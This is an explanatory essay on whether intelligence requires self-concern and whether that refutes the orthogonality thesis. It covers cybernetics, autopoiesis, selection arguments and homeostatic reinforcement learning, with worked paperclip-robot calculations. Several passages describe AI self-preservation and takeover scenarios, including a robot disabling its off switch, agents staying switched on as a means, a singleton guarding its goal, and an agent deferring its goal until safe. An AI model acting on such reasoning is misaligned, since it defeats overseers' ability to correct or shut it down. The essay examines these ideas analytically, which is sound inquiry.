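# If intelligence requires self-concern, are an AI's other goals still open to choice?

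## The orthogonality thesis, the objection from self-concern and the reply

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis this usual form in *The Superintelligent Will*. In his examples, an artificial mind far more intelligent than any human might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating pi to ever more decimal places.

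Some philosophers and biologists reject the orthogonality thesis. They argue that a genuinely intelligent system has to regulate itself and care about its own continued existence, and that such a system cannot have just any goal. The main reply is that designers would still choose which internal variables the system regulates and what it values beyond survival. Both sides borrow heavily from physiology and cybernetics (the study of self-regulation in animals and machines), and much of the disagreement is about what the borrowed terms mean.

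### Bostrom's definitions

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to another goal. In Bostrom's example, people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a "drive" to do it. Survival can be an instrumental goal or a final one, and humans often seem to value their own survival for its own sake. Bostrom thinks someone could design an AI that places no final value on its survival, though in many situations such an AI would still protect itself as a means to the things it does value.

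Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from "rationality", which some philosophers use in a more demanding sense. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. That preference may be irrational, but Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

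The thesis is a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom does not say that giving a powerful system a chosen goal would be easy in practice, and he allows exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia-style article on the safety of advanced AI, states that for a given goal, the space of possible designs contains at least one agent that pursues it intelligently.

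To refute the thesis in that form, a critic has to show that no intelligent agent of any design could have a certain goal. Showing that organisms, or one type of robot, could never have it does not count against the thesis. The natural approach is to argue from what intelligence itself requires.

### Set points and essential variables

Homeostasis is regulation that lets internal variables move but keeps them close to certain values or within certain ranges. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word, and Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, points out that Cannon deliberately chose the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same".

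The standard illustration is a room thermostat with its dial at, say, 20 °C. This is the set point, the value to which a regulating system returns a variable. The thermostat compares a thermometer's reading with the set point and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. The warmer air then changes the reading, which closes the loop. If somebody turns the dial to 15, the same machinery will hold the room at 15 just as well. In *Design for a Brain*, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1952) traced the temperature of a thermostatic bath while the control setting changed. The temperature followed the setting each time, "as if it were a goal", and he saw no need for any "vital" or "intelligent" factor to explain this.

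Body temperature looks similar. When a person overheats, the skin flushes and sweats and the metabolism slows. When the person is cold, shivering produces heat, the hairs stand up and trap air, and in extreme cold even someone almost unconscious will curl up, which exposes less surface. Textbooks often add a set point stored in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. Imeri (2017) recalls thinking that this picture was very easy to teach, but the title of his paper, *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system*, shows that he has moved away from it. *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point*, a paper about hemoglobin, describes a rival model in which a variable settles at a "balance point" where the processes acting on it cancel out, with no target level in advance. So a body's set point may sometimes be a number that an observer infers from its behavior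 rather than a target stored in the body.

A more important difference is that the thermostat is unharmed if the heating breaks and the room gets cold, whereas a body may die if its temperature regulation breaks. Ashby uses the term *essential variable* for a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive. He notes that cutting a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, whereas a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 mm of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. The range within these limits is called the viability range. For blood glucose, Ashby gives a lower limit of about 0.06 per cent, below which the tissues starve, and an upper limit of about 0.18 per cent. By his definition, an animal survives as long as its behavior takes no essential variable outside its limits.

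Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing set points from viability ranges, which are easy to confuse. Bodies shift their own set points all the time. Billman explains that during exercise, the reflex that steadies blood pressure keeps working, but around a higher value. Viability ranges are much harder to change. Ashby says that naming the species already fixes which variables are essential and what their limits are. The reply to the objection starts from the fact that nobody has yet specified the equivalent of a species for a machine that does not exist.

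### From self-production to concern

None of this gives a system a stake in its own survival. The idea that some systems have one entered biology indirectly.

In the early 1970s two biologists in Santiago, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, proposed that all living things share autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually makes its own components and boundary, and those components keep the network going. The cell is the model case, since its metabolism produces the membrane and the membrane holds the metabolism's chemistry together. A car also contains many linked processes, but none of them makes car parts. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) class living things as a peculiar kind of homeostatic machine, one that holds its own organization constant. Everything else about a living thing can change, but it disintegrates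 if it loses that organization.

Maturana and Varela denied that a cell has the purpose of keeping itself in existence. They argued that purposes belong to the way an observer describes a machine, and that all living systems likewise "are purposeless systems". In his preface to their book, the cybernetician Stafford Beer welcomed what he called the destruction of teleology (explanation in terms of purposes). Anyone who wants to use autopoiesis to show that organisms *care* about surviving therefore has to add something to the original theory.

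The philosopher Hans Jonas had been working independently on the missing part since the early 1950s. He started from metabolism. An organism stays the same organism only by constantly replacing its matter, so it depends on getting more from outside and can always fail to. Jonas thought concern comes from this constant possibility of dying, in a bacterium as much as in a person. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) joined his account to autopoiesis; Varela had evidently changed his mind by then. On their view, a system that produces itself thereby has a basic purpose, to maintain its own identity, and things around it take on meaning in relation to that purpose. Sucrose, for example, is just a molecule until a bacterium swims toward it and lives on it. They add that Jonas thought the cybernetic language of regulation was not enough to describe this.

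Weber and Varela also say that they do not mean survival for its own sake. They quote Jonas's question "duration of what?", since life would be a poor way to last if lasting were all that counted. An organism maintains a particular form of life, so its purpose has that much content from the beginning. Their reading has not simply replaced the older one. *Living systems* compares the autopoietic approach with the "enactive" approach that grew out of Varela's later work, and treats the two as disagreeing on whether purpose and value belong in a science of life at all.

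### The objection

*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims 2022) applies these ideas to AI. Sims defines self-concern as a system's tendency to bring about states compatible with its own continued self-maintenance when something disturbs it. The definition does not require beliefs, desires or self-awareness, and Sims explains it in Ashby's terms, as a return to a range of set points within which the system can keep functioning. Sims objects that researchers measure machine intelligence by scoring performance on assigned tasks that have no relevance for the machine itself, so the score reflects the designers' intelligence more than the machine's. Sims imagines a robot that recognizes threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. Such a robot seems to lack something central to intelligence. Jaeger (2023) similarly argues that living systems can set their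 own intrinsic goals because they are autopoietic, while an algorithm gets its target function from an external agent.

Put together as an argument against the orthogonality thesis, the position looks like this:

1. A genuinely intelligent system has goals of its own, over and above any that a designer has assigned to it.
2. Only a system with self-concern has goals of its own.
3. A system with self-concern organizes everything else it pursues around its own self-maintenance.
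4. So there are final goals that a genuinely intelligent system could not have, however intelligent it became.
5. So the orthogonality thesis is false of genuine intelligence.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not mention self-concern, so he can reject the argument at the first step. The argument depends heavily on what "genuinely" intelligent means. Sims quotes the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who ask whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders so myopically that it endangers itself and its ability to carry out future orders. But if the agent's purpose is to carry out those orders, ruining its chances of doing so is bad means-ends reasoning. Bostrom would also consider the agent less intelligent, without appealing to self-concern. The two notions of intelligence would differ over an agent that destroys itself because it has correctly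 calculated that this is the best way to reach its goal. Bostrom could call such an agent brilliant, while someone who accepts the first two steps has to explain what it lacks.

Arbital's blunter reply to such definitions is that if an agent can build structures that enclose a star and capture its energy, refusing to call it "intelligent" doesn't change what it can do. That seems right about the practical danger, but it leaves open whether there is a richer sort of intelligence that requires self-concern, and what goals a system with it could have.

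### The reply

The reply addresses that question. It grants the first two steps for the sake of argument and supposes that a genuinely intelligent machine does need self-concern. Somebody still has to design the machine. Sims would agree so far, since the article partly suggests ways to build self-concern into robots, such as using soft materials that let a robot sense damage to itself. According to the reply, designers can still choose which variables the machine regulates and what it values besides survival.

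Either claim could be false while the other is true. Suppose physics settles the essential variables, so that any machine with a battery and a body must keep its charge up and its processors cool. The designer can't change that, but might still be free to give the machine a love of chess. Or suppose the designer can choose the regulated variables, but whatever else the machine pursues is a means of keeping those variables in range. The machine will then play chess only as long as chess keeps it running, and the designer can't make it value the game for its own sake.

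Critics can accordingly attack in two places. Against the free choice of variables, they can argue that a set point somebody else picked is not the machine's own concern, in which case the designer has not met the condition in step 1 at all. Against the free choice of other values, they have to rely on step 3, and step 3 is vague. "Organizes everything else around" could mean several things, and Sims does not go for the most extreme of them, conceding that intelligence is not limited to solving problems of survival. There are three possible answers to what a need to survive does to a system's other goals:

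- Survival is the only final goal. Whatever else the system pursues, it pursues as a means of staying in existence. Arbital lists nearly this view, that any AI will turn out to pursue only its own survival as a final end, among the positions that the orthogonality thesis contradicts. If it is correct, genuinely intelligent systems do not differ in their final goals at all.
- Survival limits the other final goals. The system can value things for their own sake, provided that they are compatible with its continued self-maintenance. A goal that required its immediate destruction would be out. The harm to the thesis then depends on how many goals go out with it.
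- Survival is one final goal added to an arbitrary set. The system values its own survival and also paperclips, or sand grains, or anything else its designer likes. Strictly speaking, no genuinely intelligent agent would then value paperclips *alone*, so the thesis would need an amendment. It would be a small one. Bostrom's "more or less" already leaves room for exceptions, and anybody who worries about an AI that turns everything into paperclips will not worry less on hearing that it would also like to stay alive.

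## The view that survival is a genuine agent's only final goal

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, defends the most extreme of these three answers, that a genuine agent has no final goal except survival. The argument rests on defining an agent as an autopoietic system that acts on its own behalf. For Bruiger, the only true agents anyone has met so far are organisms, "especially other people", and everything else is a tool that runs its program, with any goals belonging to the programmers. Jaeger draws a similar line between organisms and algorithms. Bruiger thinks it makes no sense to talk of giving an agent a final goal other than its own existence.

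If survival is a genuine agent's only final goal, the orthogonality thesis isn't true of anything, because tools have no final goals and all agents have the same one.

Bruiger applies this to computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Russell argues that an intelligent enough robot will see that it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it will disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Bruiger objects that a tool has no concept of its own existence and won't defend itself unless somebody has also told it to let nothing get in its way. In his view, a true agent would defend itself without that instruction, and it might or might not agree to fetch the coffee.

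Bruiger seems to underrate what planning alone can do in a tool. Arbital points out that a mind can predict how many paperclips a policy would produce, then search for policies that produce many. A system that does this will give a low score to any policy under which somebody soon switches it off, because it predicts few paperclips. It doesn't need a separate instruction to overcome obstacles. Bruiger could still deny that the paperclips are the system's own goal, and the reply to the objection accepts that for the sake of argument, since the claim that matters here is about agents.

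Freestone's *There is only one goal* reaches nearly the same conclusion by arguing from evolution. It starts from "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that manages someone's calendar might protect itself so that it can keep managing the calendar. Freestone agrees that the AI might protect itself, but thinks self-perpetuation is the final goal and managing the calendar is the means.

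Freestone's model is a bacterium, *Aliivibrio fischeri*, that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium constantly releases small amounts of a signaling substance, which drifts away in open water but builds up inside the squid, where the bacteria are crowded together. Each bacterium also has a detector that responds only to a high concentration of the substance, by turning on the genes for producing light. The glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid supplies the bacteria with sugar. It would be strange to say that the bacteria stay alive in order to glow, and Freestone expects it to be just as strange to say that an AI stays alive in order to make paperclips.

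Even if this view refutes the orthogonality thesis, it gives no reason to worry less about AI. Bruiger concludes that nobody should build an artificial agent at all, and Freestone concludes that an AI generally more capable than humans would "obviously kill us".

Freestone argues first that every other aim requires survival, and second that agents whose aims do not help them survive will disappear. These arguments support different conclusions. Bruiger relies on something closer to the first.

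### From precondition to purpose

Freestone calls self-perpetuation a "necessary precondition" for any behavior, and argues that it has priority because a thing can perpetuate itself and do nothing else, but can't do anything else without perpetuating itself. Freestone infers that self-perpetuation is the "final" goal, or perhaps the only one.

The premise is roughly true, although an agent only has to last as long as its goal takes. A machine whose only goal is to finish a certain proof by noon doesn't need to survive past noon. The bigger problem is the inference. If a woman drives four hundred miles to see her sister and has to stop for fuel, she could buy the fuel without making the visit, but she couldn't make the visit without buying the fuel. This is Freestone's asymmetry, and nobody would conclude that she visits her sister for the sake of the fuel. Means and ends are very often related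 in this way. The asymmetry therefore fits Bostrom's view, in which survival serves the other goals, at least as well as it fits Freestone's.

Survival is also just one precondition among many. Playing chess, for example, requires a supply of energy and a planet or spacecraft to play on. If being required for an aim made something the purpose of that aim, the energy and the planet or spacecraft would each be the purpose of chess too.

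Bruiger distinguishes a condition from a goal in a footnote about reproduction. If organisms preserved themselves in order to replicate, survival would be only a means. Bruiger answers that replication need not be regarded as a goal, because it is simply a condition for metabolism to continue. That is a fair answer, but survival is likewise a condition for playing chess, and Bruiger gives no reason to treat the condition as the goal in the case of survival but not in the case of replication.

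Philosophers have argued about this inference for decades because of the novelist Ayn Rand, who held that life is the ultimate value. Rand imagined an immortal robot that nothing could damage or change. She thought it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), the philosopher Robert Nozick replied by asking whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it.

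Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, accepts Rand's robot example but still resists her conclusion. Moen grants that life makes values possible, that valuing things is part of living, and that values exist only for living agents. Even together, these claims show only that values presuppose life, not that life is the ultimate value. Check Your Premises, a website about Rand's philosophy, quotes a similar objection that a person could consistently regard survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one dedicated to the glory of God.

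Rand's thesis was about what people *should* value. Moen distinguishes it from the psychological thesis that people in fact value only what promotes their lives. Moen thinks the psychological thesis is plainly false and gives suicide as the most obvious counterexample. Rand could agree, but Bruiger and Freestone make a claim about what agents actually pursue, so the counterexample applies directly to them.

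### Organisms that exist only by maintaining themselves

Defenders of the view have a better answer, which is that the car in the example exists whether or not it has fuel, whereas an organism exists only as long as it carries out the activities that maintain it. Survival is therefore more than a precondition for pursuing its other goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* attributes to Rand the view that organisms are necessarily organized around furthering their life functions because they depend on self-maintenance to exist. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, adds that an autopoietic system's environment matters to it because the system depends on that environment. On this version of the view, things matter to an agent only through their connection with staying alive.

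That may well be enough to show that an autopoietic agent always has survival among its final goals, but it is much harder to show that survival is its only one. Moen discusses a similar argument by Nathaniel Branden, an associate of Rand's. Branden argues that anyone who acts values life, since acting is part of living, and so contradicts herself if she makes anything else her standard. Moen grants that acting implies valuing life. But a person only has to value her life to some extent to avoid the contradiction. A hedonist can value her life passionately, since all her pleasures are in it, and still hold pleasure as her ultimate value.

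The phrase "organized around" also needs a reading that singles out survival from everything else organisms bring about. Huemer goes through the possible readings in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, and none of them makes survival the only goal. If the phrase refers to what an organism's activities result in, they produce body heat and copies of genes as well as continued life. If it refers to what natural selection has shaped the organism to do, that is to copy its genes, and survival is only part of doing so. If it refers to what a conscious being aims at, people often aim at other things.

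Suppose a student could become a cellist or a botanist, and the two lives would be equally long and equally safe. If survival were her only final goal, she would have no reason to prefer either. Yet real people can agonize over such a choice for months. A defender of the view could look for some tiny difference in life expectancy, but would then have to claim that people were agonizing about that difference.

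The example also shows a gap in Freestone's discussion of the paperclip maximizer, the standard imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Freestone says that it had better put self-preservation before paperclips, and then that it will make paperclips only if doing so boosts its own survival. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because an agent could give survival absolute priority and still spend its leftover time and energy on paperclips for their own sake.

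Bruiger comes close to admitting all this. Bruiger writes that human beings conceive and pursue goals that appear independent of their final goal as organisms, and sometimes even contrary to it, which gives the impression that an agent can adopt any goal. According to Bruiger, this is true in principle, as an ideal, but not in fact, because people remain "motivated very much" by their embodied existence.

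This is a large concession, because Bostrom claimed only what is possible "in principle". "Very much" is also weaker than "only", and people are Bruiger's own best examples of true agents, so a true agent can do whatever people can do. Bruiger might answer that the contrary goals belong to the self, which has become partly detached from the body's goals, and that artificial agents would not have such a self by default. That could be true, but a designer who wanted an agent with a detached self would try to build it in, and the human case shows that a self-producing system can have one.

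### Goals under selection

Freestone's other argument, which doesn't depend on what anything is *for*, is that things that fail to perpetuate themselves tend to disappear. Freestone admits that this is a tautology, and expects it to apply to AI systems as it does to squid. On this view, a system whose activities don't help to keep it going will sooner or later crash, or its owners will delete or replace it. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an older post by Berglas on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the idea with a pencil balanced on its point. With skill it may stay up for quite a while, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself.

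An argument of this kind cannot show that a goal is impossible, because agents with useless goals can lose the competition only if such agents can exist. Freestone gives examples of them: predators overrun their prey and then starve, new parasites are sometimes so virulent that they wipe out their hosts and themselves, and almost every species that ever existed is extinct. Freestone also imagines an AI that gains immense power, destroys humanity in pursuit of some doomed project, and then shuts down because nobody is running the power plants. Freestone calls this system mindless and says that in the long run competence is taking actions that lead to self-perpetuation. By that definition the AI was never competent, even though it outwitted everybody on Earth.

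The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) gives a more careful version of this view in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April. The writer concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible in principle, but disputes "empirical orthogonality", the idea that real systems could plausibly end up with arbitrary, stupid goals after training, self-modification and competition. Among agents that compete in rich environments, lumpenspace argues, those whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open will have a steady advantage.

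The reason is partly that a fixed goal takes extra work to maintain. A mind that maximizes paperclips has to reinterpret "paperclip", a rough human category for bits of bent wire, each time it revises its picture of physics. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. A rival that simply wants more capability has to do neither. As further evidence, lumpenspace points to what happened to human drives. Evolution presumably gave people an urge to explore the next valley and a wish for status, and these drives have somehow turned into mapping the cosmic microwave background and an obsession with chess that ruins some people's lives.

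The human evidence seems mixed. It suggests that intelligence transforms the goals it starts with. But the post also mentions birth control, monasteries and concern for dead strangers, which look more like goals becoming more varied than like steps toward a single goal that selection favors.

The proponents also disagree about where selection leads. Freestone thinks it leads to self-perpetuation, Berglas to the propagation of genes, and lumpenspace to the growth of intelligence. One early commenter on the 2026 post doubted lumpenspace's answer, pointing out that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings well. The commenter argued that if small programs could copy themselves almost effortlessly and take useful tricks from one another, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete the very clever ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with humans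 for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is true of humans and ants, but it doesn't show what would happen with programs that copy themselves in seconds.

### A worked example

The arithmetic of selection is simple, and it shows both why the argument is appealing and how much it takes for granted. Suppose two kinds of self-copying machine start out in equal numbers. They are identical except that one kind also likes to carve patterns into asteroids, for no further reason, and spends enough on this to leave 1 per cent fewer copies in each generation. After *t* generations, the number of carvers divided by the number of non-carvers is

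0.99^*t*

The ratio of carvers to rivals falls to one half after 69 generations. After 500 it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Nobody attacked the carvers. They have almost disappeared because of a disadvantage too small to notice from one generation to the next.

How fast carvers decline depends heavily on how much carving disadvantages them. If it reduces their numbers relative to rivals by 0.1 per cent each generation, there are still 61 per cent as many carvers as rivals after 500 generations, and the figure takes about 5,000 generations to fall to 0.7 per cent. If the reduction is 0.01 per cent, the figure after 500 generations is 95 per cent.

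The calculation also assumes that the machines copy themselves and that the copies inherit the taste for carving. A system that repairs itself instead of copying itself has no generations. The machines must also vary, because if they all carve, there are no rivals to overtake them.

The carvers also die out only if there is competition for something scarce, so that the others use up the energy or room the carvers need. Suppose there is no such competition, and each non-carver leaves 1.02 machines per generation on average, so that each carver leaves 1.0098. After 500 generations there are about 130 times as many carvers as at the beginning. They are a tiny minority of a vast population, but they carve more asteroids than ever.

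Finally, the calculation leaves out enforcement, where someone rewards or punishes machines for having the goal. If people decide which machines to copy, and they like carved asteroids, then being copied makes up for the effort of carving. Similarly, the owner of Freestone's calendar assistant keeps it running because it manages the calendar, so caring about the calendar may be its best survival strategy. Selection by customers could preserve a goal that the designer chose, or at least the appearance of it.

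An extra goal might also be no disadvantage while the competition lasts. A machine that wants to carve asteroids, and understands its situation, can copy itself just as fast as its rivals and put off the carving until it is safe to begin. One commenter on the 2026 post described a paperclip maximizer that works on its own intelligence for most of the history of the universe and turns to paperclips near the end. The post itself accepts that an agent can do science and hoard computing power "for now" without valuing them for their own sake, but argues that selection also depends on whether a set of motives holds up through repeated self-modification. The argument therefore depends on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep "paperclip" translated in the meantime. The post gives no estimate, though a 1 per cent disadvantage would bring such agents close to extinction, while one of 0.01 per cent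 would hardly affect them.

### A single dominant system

The carvers in the example lose to a rival, but a system that has already defeated or absorbed all its rivals leaves no second population to compare it with. Writers on AI call such a system a singleton, and lumpenspace accepts that it is the crux of the dispute. A system with a stupid goal may only have to win once, if it can then prevent any further competition.

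The post replies that a singleton would still need intelligence to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its own descendants. In the comments, lumpenspace added that Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire each dominated a world of their own, and none escaped selection. A singleton will either keep becoming more intelligent or decay, and if it decays, selection starts again among its parts. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) makes the related argument that minds and political systems are never fully unified, and that they hold together mainly while acting against outside resistance and soon fall back into incoherence without it.

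These replies have some force against the idea of a perfectly stable ruler, but less against the idea of a stable goal. If guarding a galaxy full of paperclips takes enormous intelligence, a paperclip maximizer has an excellent reason to become that intelligent, but no new reason to stop wanting paperclips. The empires also had to govern through people who had their own aims, and who died and left successors to be taught from scratch. Software might not share this weakness. A program can make exact copies of itself, compare each one with the original and delete any that differ, which would remove the variation that selection works on. It is an open question whether a program could keep this up for millions of years while its parts go on learning new things, and Palladium's doubts about that are reasonable.

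A system that protects its goals can resist selection even without ruling the world, if the protection takes few enough resources. The 2026 post suggests that a reflective mind would not want to protect a goal once it noticed that the goal was an accident of training. A commenter gave the good answer that people already know their values are an accident of evolution and still care about them. The post's arguments about resources and competition may explain why an agent with an awkward goal would lose, but they don't explain why it would change its mind.

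### Possible goals and likely goals

Some readers of the post complained that it attacked a view nobody held. One wrote that competition of course makes some goals more likely than others, but that the thesis was never about that. Defenders of the thesis sometimes invite this confusion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "orthogonality" a poor name for such a weak claim about possibility. Moving from that claim to a prediction about the AI systems companies will actually build requires further premises, and selection is a good reason to question those premises.

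The stronger form of the thesis, which lumpenspace named as the target, is that an intelligent agent with a certain goal involves no extra difficulty beyond the difficulty of the goal itself, in Arbital's wording. Most of the selection argument does not count against this form either, because a machine may be easy to build and still do badly against competitors. The exception is the argument about the difficulty of translation. If a mind really has to work harder to hold on to "paperclip" than to "more intelligence", then some goals are harder than others to combine with high intelligence, even without rivals. That would count against the strong form but not against Bostrom's claim about what is possible "in principle".

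So only the argument from precondition to purpose threatens the thesis as Bostrom stated it, because only that argument is about which goals a genuine agent could have. Combined with the point about self-maintenance, it supports the conclusion that survival would be one of them. The selection argument rules out no goal, but it may matter more in practice. Someone who releases large numbers of self-copying systems to compete for resources should expect their goals to drift toward whatever gets them copied, even if the original design was exactly right. There is much less reason to expect this drift from a single system whose builder can check that its successors keep its goals.

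## The reply that designers choose what is regulated and what else is valued

According to this reply, designers still make most of the important choices, even if every genuinely intelligent machine must have its own survival among its final goals. The best support for this comes from the theory of regulation.

### Conditions first, mechanism second

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, proposed a machine for solving problems too hard for its builders. In his example, an economy, the builders first write down the conditions they want: fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and more than £500 a year for every family. The machine then searches for a way of organizing society that is stable under those conditions. Ashby compares the builders to a gardener who chooses the mesh of a sieve and leaves the sieve to separate the stones from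 the soil.

The search connects the economy to a solver that comes to rest only when the builders' chosen conditions hold. Until then, the solver keeps feeding random changes into the economy. Each disturbs the other, so the pair can settle only in a state where both are at rest, and any such state meets the builders' conditions. Ashby's Homeostat was a small working version, with four boxes of components, each with a needle. It went through settings from a table of random numbers until all four needles were steady at the center. The table supplied about 300,000 combinations, and nobody had worked out beforehand which ones would succeed.

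Ashby also proves that such a system, if it settles at all, settles in an acceptable state, whatever rule sorts states into acceptable and unacceptable. He introduces the idea with survival, and adds that most social and economic problems likewise involve keeping "certain variables within assigned limits". The word "assigned" is important for the reply because the same kind of mechanism can enforce limits fixed by physiology, such as those on a person's blood sugar, and limits that somebody has to assign, such as one on unemployment.

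The theorem sets no limit on how long the search will take. Suppose a solution consists of a thousand settings with a hundred options each. A solver that had to test every combination would in practice never finish. If it could find the right option for each setting separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one per second. So some conditions are far harder to meet than others, which fits Arbital's proviso that an agent can pursue a goal only as well as the goal's own difficulty allows.

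A designer also has more control than an animal trainer. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby describes a circus seal that balances a ball on its nose. The trainer picks the trick, and the seal learns it because doing so brings more rewards or fewer punishments. But the trainer has to work with whatever the seal already finds rewarding, whereas someone who builds a learning machine also decides what the machine finds rewarding.

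### Reward as a fall in drive

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* that researchers write the reward by hand. For example, someone training a driverless car might reward it for arriving quickly and penalize it for breaking traffic laws. Nobody does this for animals in the wild, so their brains must generate the reward themselves.

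Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an outcome is rewarding insofar as it relieves a bodily need. They represent the animal's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable, such as temperature or glucose. The set points together make up another point in that space. The *drive* is a number that measures how far apart the two points are:

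D = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the present value of one variable and h*ᵢ is its set point. For each variable, the formula raises the gap between them to the power n, then adds the results and takes the m-th root. If n and m are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance between the present values and the set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. Water is therefore rewarding to a thirsty animal, but once the animal reaches its set point, more water counts as a punishment.

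An agent that learns from this reward can also learn to counter a disturbance before it happens. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the signal without the alcohol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up at the signal kept its temperature closer to normal after the alcohol.

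### A robot that regulates paperclips

The same formula can describe a robot that regulates its battery and its stock of paperclips. Suppose the battery is at 60 with a set point of 80, and the stock is at 40 with a set point of 100. The gaps are 20 and 60, so with n = m = 2 the drive is √(20² + 60²), or about 63.2.

The robot can now recharge or make 20 clips. A full recharge closes the battery gap and leaves a drive of 60, so it earns a reward of 3.2. Making 20 clips uses 5 units of charge and leaves gaps of 25 for the battery and 40 for the clips. The drive falls to 47.2, which earns 16.1, so the robot makes the clips. If it keeps choosing the action that earns more, it will make another 20 clips, recharge, make the last 20 and recharge again, which brings both variables to their set points.

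The calculation is the same if the robot's goal is to treat patients instead of making paperclips. A robot that has treated 40 patients out of 100 has the same drive of 63.2, and treating 20 more using 5 units of charge gives the same reward of 16.1. The robot would need to know very different things about the world, but the learning rule stays the same.

In both versions, closing either gap is rewarding in itself. The robot doesn't have to regard clips or patients as a means of keeping its battery charged, as it would if survival were its only final goal.

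### Why reward and stability coincide

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that gets as much of this reward as possible also keeps its variables as close to their set points as possible. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future, multiplying each reward by a number γ, smaller than 1, for every step of delay. If D₀ is the drive at the beginning, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on, the total discounted reward is

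(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later, with a plus sign and slightly less weight. Collecting the terms gives, for any path that ends at the set points,

total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

where the total discounted drive is D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ and so on. The agent can't change its starting drive, so the only way to get more reward is to have less drive along the way.

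For example, with γ at 0.9, the robot's sequence above has a total discounted drive of 99.5 and earns a discounted reward of 53.3. If the robot instead recharges first, then makes all 60 clips, then recharges again, the drive is 125.3 and the reward is 50.7. Without discounting, both sequences would earn the same reward, 63.2, and so would one that let the battery run close to empty before restoring everything to its target level. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future, since an agent that didn't could risk its life without losing any reward.

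The derivation doesn't depend on what the variables measure, or even on the formula for the drive. The algebra works for any number that depends on the agent's condition and reaches zero at the end, so the proof applies to a paperclip count as well as to a glucose level. The stability is "physiological" only because Keramati and Gutkin chose physiological variables.

This generality also limits what the theorem implies about survival. The theorem would still hold for a robot with a battery set point of 2, but the robot's best policy would be to keep its battery almost flat. Seeking reward protects the robot only if the set point lies well inside the viability range. So a designer who has to build in self-concern can't ignore the battery or choose just any set point for it. The reply therefore depends mostly on the designer's freedom to choose what else the robot regulates or values.

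### What the designer has to fill in

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution may have tuned the set points and the exponents n and m in animals. In a robot, someone has to choose them, and each one can change what the robot does. Every case in the table starts with the battery at 60 and the stock at 40.

| Settings | Reward for recharging | Reward for making 20 clips |
|---|---|---|
| n = m = 2, clip set point 100 | 3.2 | 16.1 |
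| The same, with the squared battery gap multiplied by 16 | 40 | −7.7 |
| n = m = 1, clip set point 100 | 20 | 15 |
| n = m = 2, clip set point 50 | 12.4 | −4.6 |

Of the settings in the table, only the original ones lead the robot to make clips. Recharging becomes the better choice when the weight on the squared battery gap passes 3.2, and making clips is punished when the weight passes about 8.9.

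The published formula has no weights, but the choice of units has the same effect. If the robot measured its battery in units a quarter the size, the gap would be 80 instead of 20, and its square would be 16 times as large. Explicit weights also have a precedent. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier learning model by Konidaris and Barto that weighted each drive by its current priority.

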